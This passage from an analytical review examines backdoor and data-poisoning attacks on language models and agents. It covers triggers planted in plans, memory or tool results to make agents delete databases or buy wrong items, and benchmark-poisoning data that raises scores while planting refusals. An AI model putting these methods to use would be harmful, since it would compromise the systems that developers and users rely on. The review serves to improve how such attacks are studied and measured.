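The definition of the target explains part of this. The attacker's answer is 2.1 times the correct one, so a model has to solve the problem to produce the attacker's answer. Without an attack, Llama-2-7B solved 21.2% of the problems and Llama-3-70B solved 88.5%. The rate at which models added the extra step is a better measure of whether they followed the trigger, and it varied much less between models.

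In *BackdoorLLM*'s StrategyQA test, the attacker wants the model to give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions. For all five Llama models, accuracy under attack and the rate of target answers add up to between 99.6% and 100%, as they would if both were measured on the same triggered questions. In that case, the accuracy doesn't measure side effects. Even without an attack, the target rate would equal the model's normal error rate, which was 35.5% for Llama-2-7B.

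Two of Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show why it matters to measure accuracy on questions without the trigger. On StrategyQA, that accuracy hardly changed, from 83.0% to 82.5%, while the model gave the attacker's answer to 80.8% of triggered questions. On GSM8K, it gave the attacker's answer to a similar share of triggered questions, 73.3%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 72.5% to 4.6%. All the examples in the GSM8K prompt contained the extra step, so the prompt didn't teach the model to use it only on triggered questions, and the result was more a general fault than a backdoor.

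### Agents that work in several steps

An agent is a language model that plans, looks up stored information and uses tools over several steps. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, drive a simulated car and shop on the web. The attacks place triggers in the plans, stored documents or tool results that the agent reads. They apparently do not change the weights of commercial models, so most are not backdoors in the sense used for SST-2.

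Each task has its own definition of success. The attacker wants a wrong answer from the question-answering agent, a destructive operation such as deleting a database from the coding agent, an unsafe manoeuvre such as a sudden stop from the driving agent, and the purchase of the wrong item from the web agent. These are the ASRs with GPT-4o-mini:

| Attack | Where the trigger enters | Code | Questions | Driving | Web |
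|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | Planning | 61.1% | 23.9% | 57.7% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG | Memory | 92.3% | 91.3% | 77.2% | 4.5% |
| TrojanRAG | Memory | 92.9% | 39.1% | 95.3% | 3.6% |
| AgentPoison | Memory | 98.0% | 48.9% | 92.7% | 8.9% |
| AdvAgent | Tools | 86.7% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 2.5% |
| DemonAgent | Tools | 3.7% | 26.5% | 61.9% | 4.5% |

AgentPoison was the best attack on code but only third on questions. No attack did well on the web task with this model, but four of the six exceeded 95% on it with Gemini 3 Flash. An attack's result on one agent is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another.

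Feng and colleagues argue that an attack's point of entry matters more than the task. For GPT models, the average attack success rate was 43.6% through planning, 78.0% through memory and 60.3% through tools. These averages leave out the web task, where all three memory attacks failed on GPT-4o-mini. The tools figure also combines two attacks with very different averages, 88% for AdvAgent and 33% for DemonAgent. The abstract presents the same three numbers as rates of trigger "persistence", but they are attack success rates and don't measure how many steps a trigger survived.

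The paper's question-answering figures, as reported, don't support its main warning that an agent can be under an attacker's control while still doing its job well. With GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG succeeded 91.3% of the time, and accuracy under attack was 56.3%. By the paper's definitions, both rates describe the same triggered runs, and an attack succeeds by producing a wrong answer, so the rates should add up to at most 100%. They add up to about 148%. Perhaps accuracy was measured on other runs, or an attack could count as successful at an intermediate step.

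The driving results also lack a clean-model baseline. GPT-4o-mini completed only 39.5% of the driving tasks safely without an attack, so the attack may not have caused all the sudden stops.

### A test with labels, choices and free text

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested classification, multiple-choice and open-ended questions in one study. Their attacker supplies training data that both improves a model's benchmark score and plants a backdoor. The better score gives a developer a reason to use the data.

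| Task | Trigger | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | A change in how the options are labelled | The content of option A |
| Sentiment of tweets (TweetEval) | Text about AI | "Negative" |
| Open-ended questions (FalseReject) | Harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing harm from drugs | A refusal |

The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, in five scenarios. In some, the attacker controls the training data. In others, the attacker poisons the benchmark's test questions, and the developer trains on them or on rewritten versions. With 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, the benchmark score improved in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the attack success rate on held-out triggered inputs was between 82.3% and 100%. The attack success rate stayed above 90% even when the developer had a language model write new examples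 and then removed those that resembled the test questions.

Wu and colleagues also define a metric for the gain in attack success rate over the original model, which serves the same purpose as subtracting the clean-model baseline. This metric is particularly useful for refusals, because cautious models sometimes refuse harmless requests about self-harm even without a backdoor.

The study found similar success on three tasks, but the trigger and the target change with the task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the output format. It therefore doesn't show that attack success on labelling tasks predicts success on free-text tasks. The open-ended task also has a simple target, since a response either is a refusal or isn't. Refusals were easy to plant in *BackdoorLLM* too, where results for insults and labels differed widely.

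BenchDoor weakens one common use of the old datasets, which is to check for a drop in clean performance as a sign of damage. Here the score goes up, so an owner who chose between two models by their benchmark results would pick the one with the backdoor.

### Cheap probes or poor stand-ins?

There is a good case for keeping SST-2 and AG News as controlled probes, because researchers can see more clearly which part of a trigger matters when the outputs are fixed labels rather than essays. Wen and colleagues' experiment with token positions, for example, would have been much harder without fixed labels.

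There is also a strong case against using these datasets as stand-ins for current uses. Attack success rates on label tasks are often too close to 100% to rank attacks, and the rankings they did produce didn't match those for harmful requests. Given ICLAttack's results on factual questions, an attack's failure on label tasks isn't good evidence that it will fail elsewhere. Neither dataset includes anything comparable to a biased recommendation or a deleted database.

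Saving money is a weaker reason to use the old datasets than it used to be. *AutoBackdoor* reports that a complete test on Llama-3.1-8B, from choosing the trigger to fine-tuning, takes 21 minutes and costs about 30 cents in computing. Careful scoring is now the expensive part, because somebody has to read enough outputs to check the judge.

The two kinds of test work best when used together on the same backdoor. If an attack is meant to make an assistant recommend a brand, the tester can compare the assistant's recommendations with a clean model's, then use a small labelling task with the same trigger to find out which words activate the backdoor. A high score on the labelling task alone would be weak evidence that the attack changes the recommendations.
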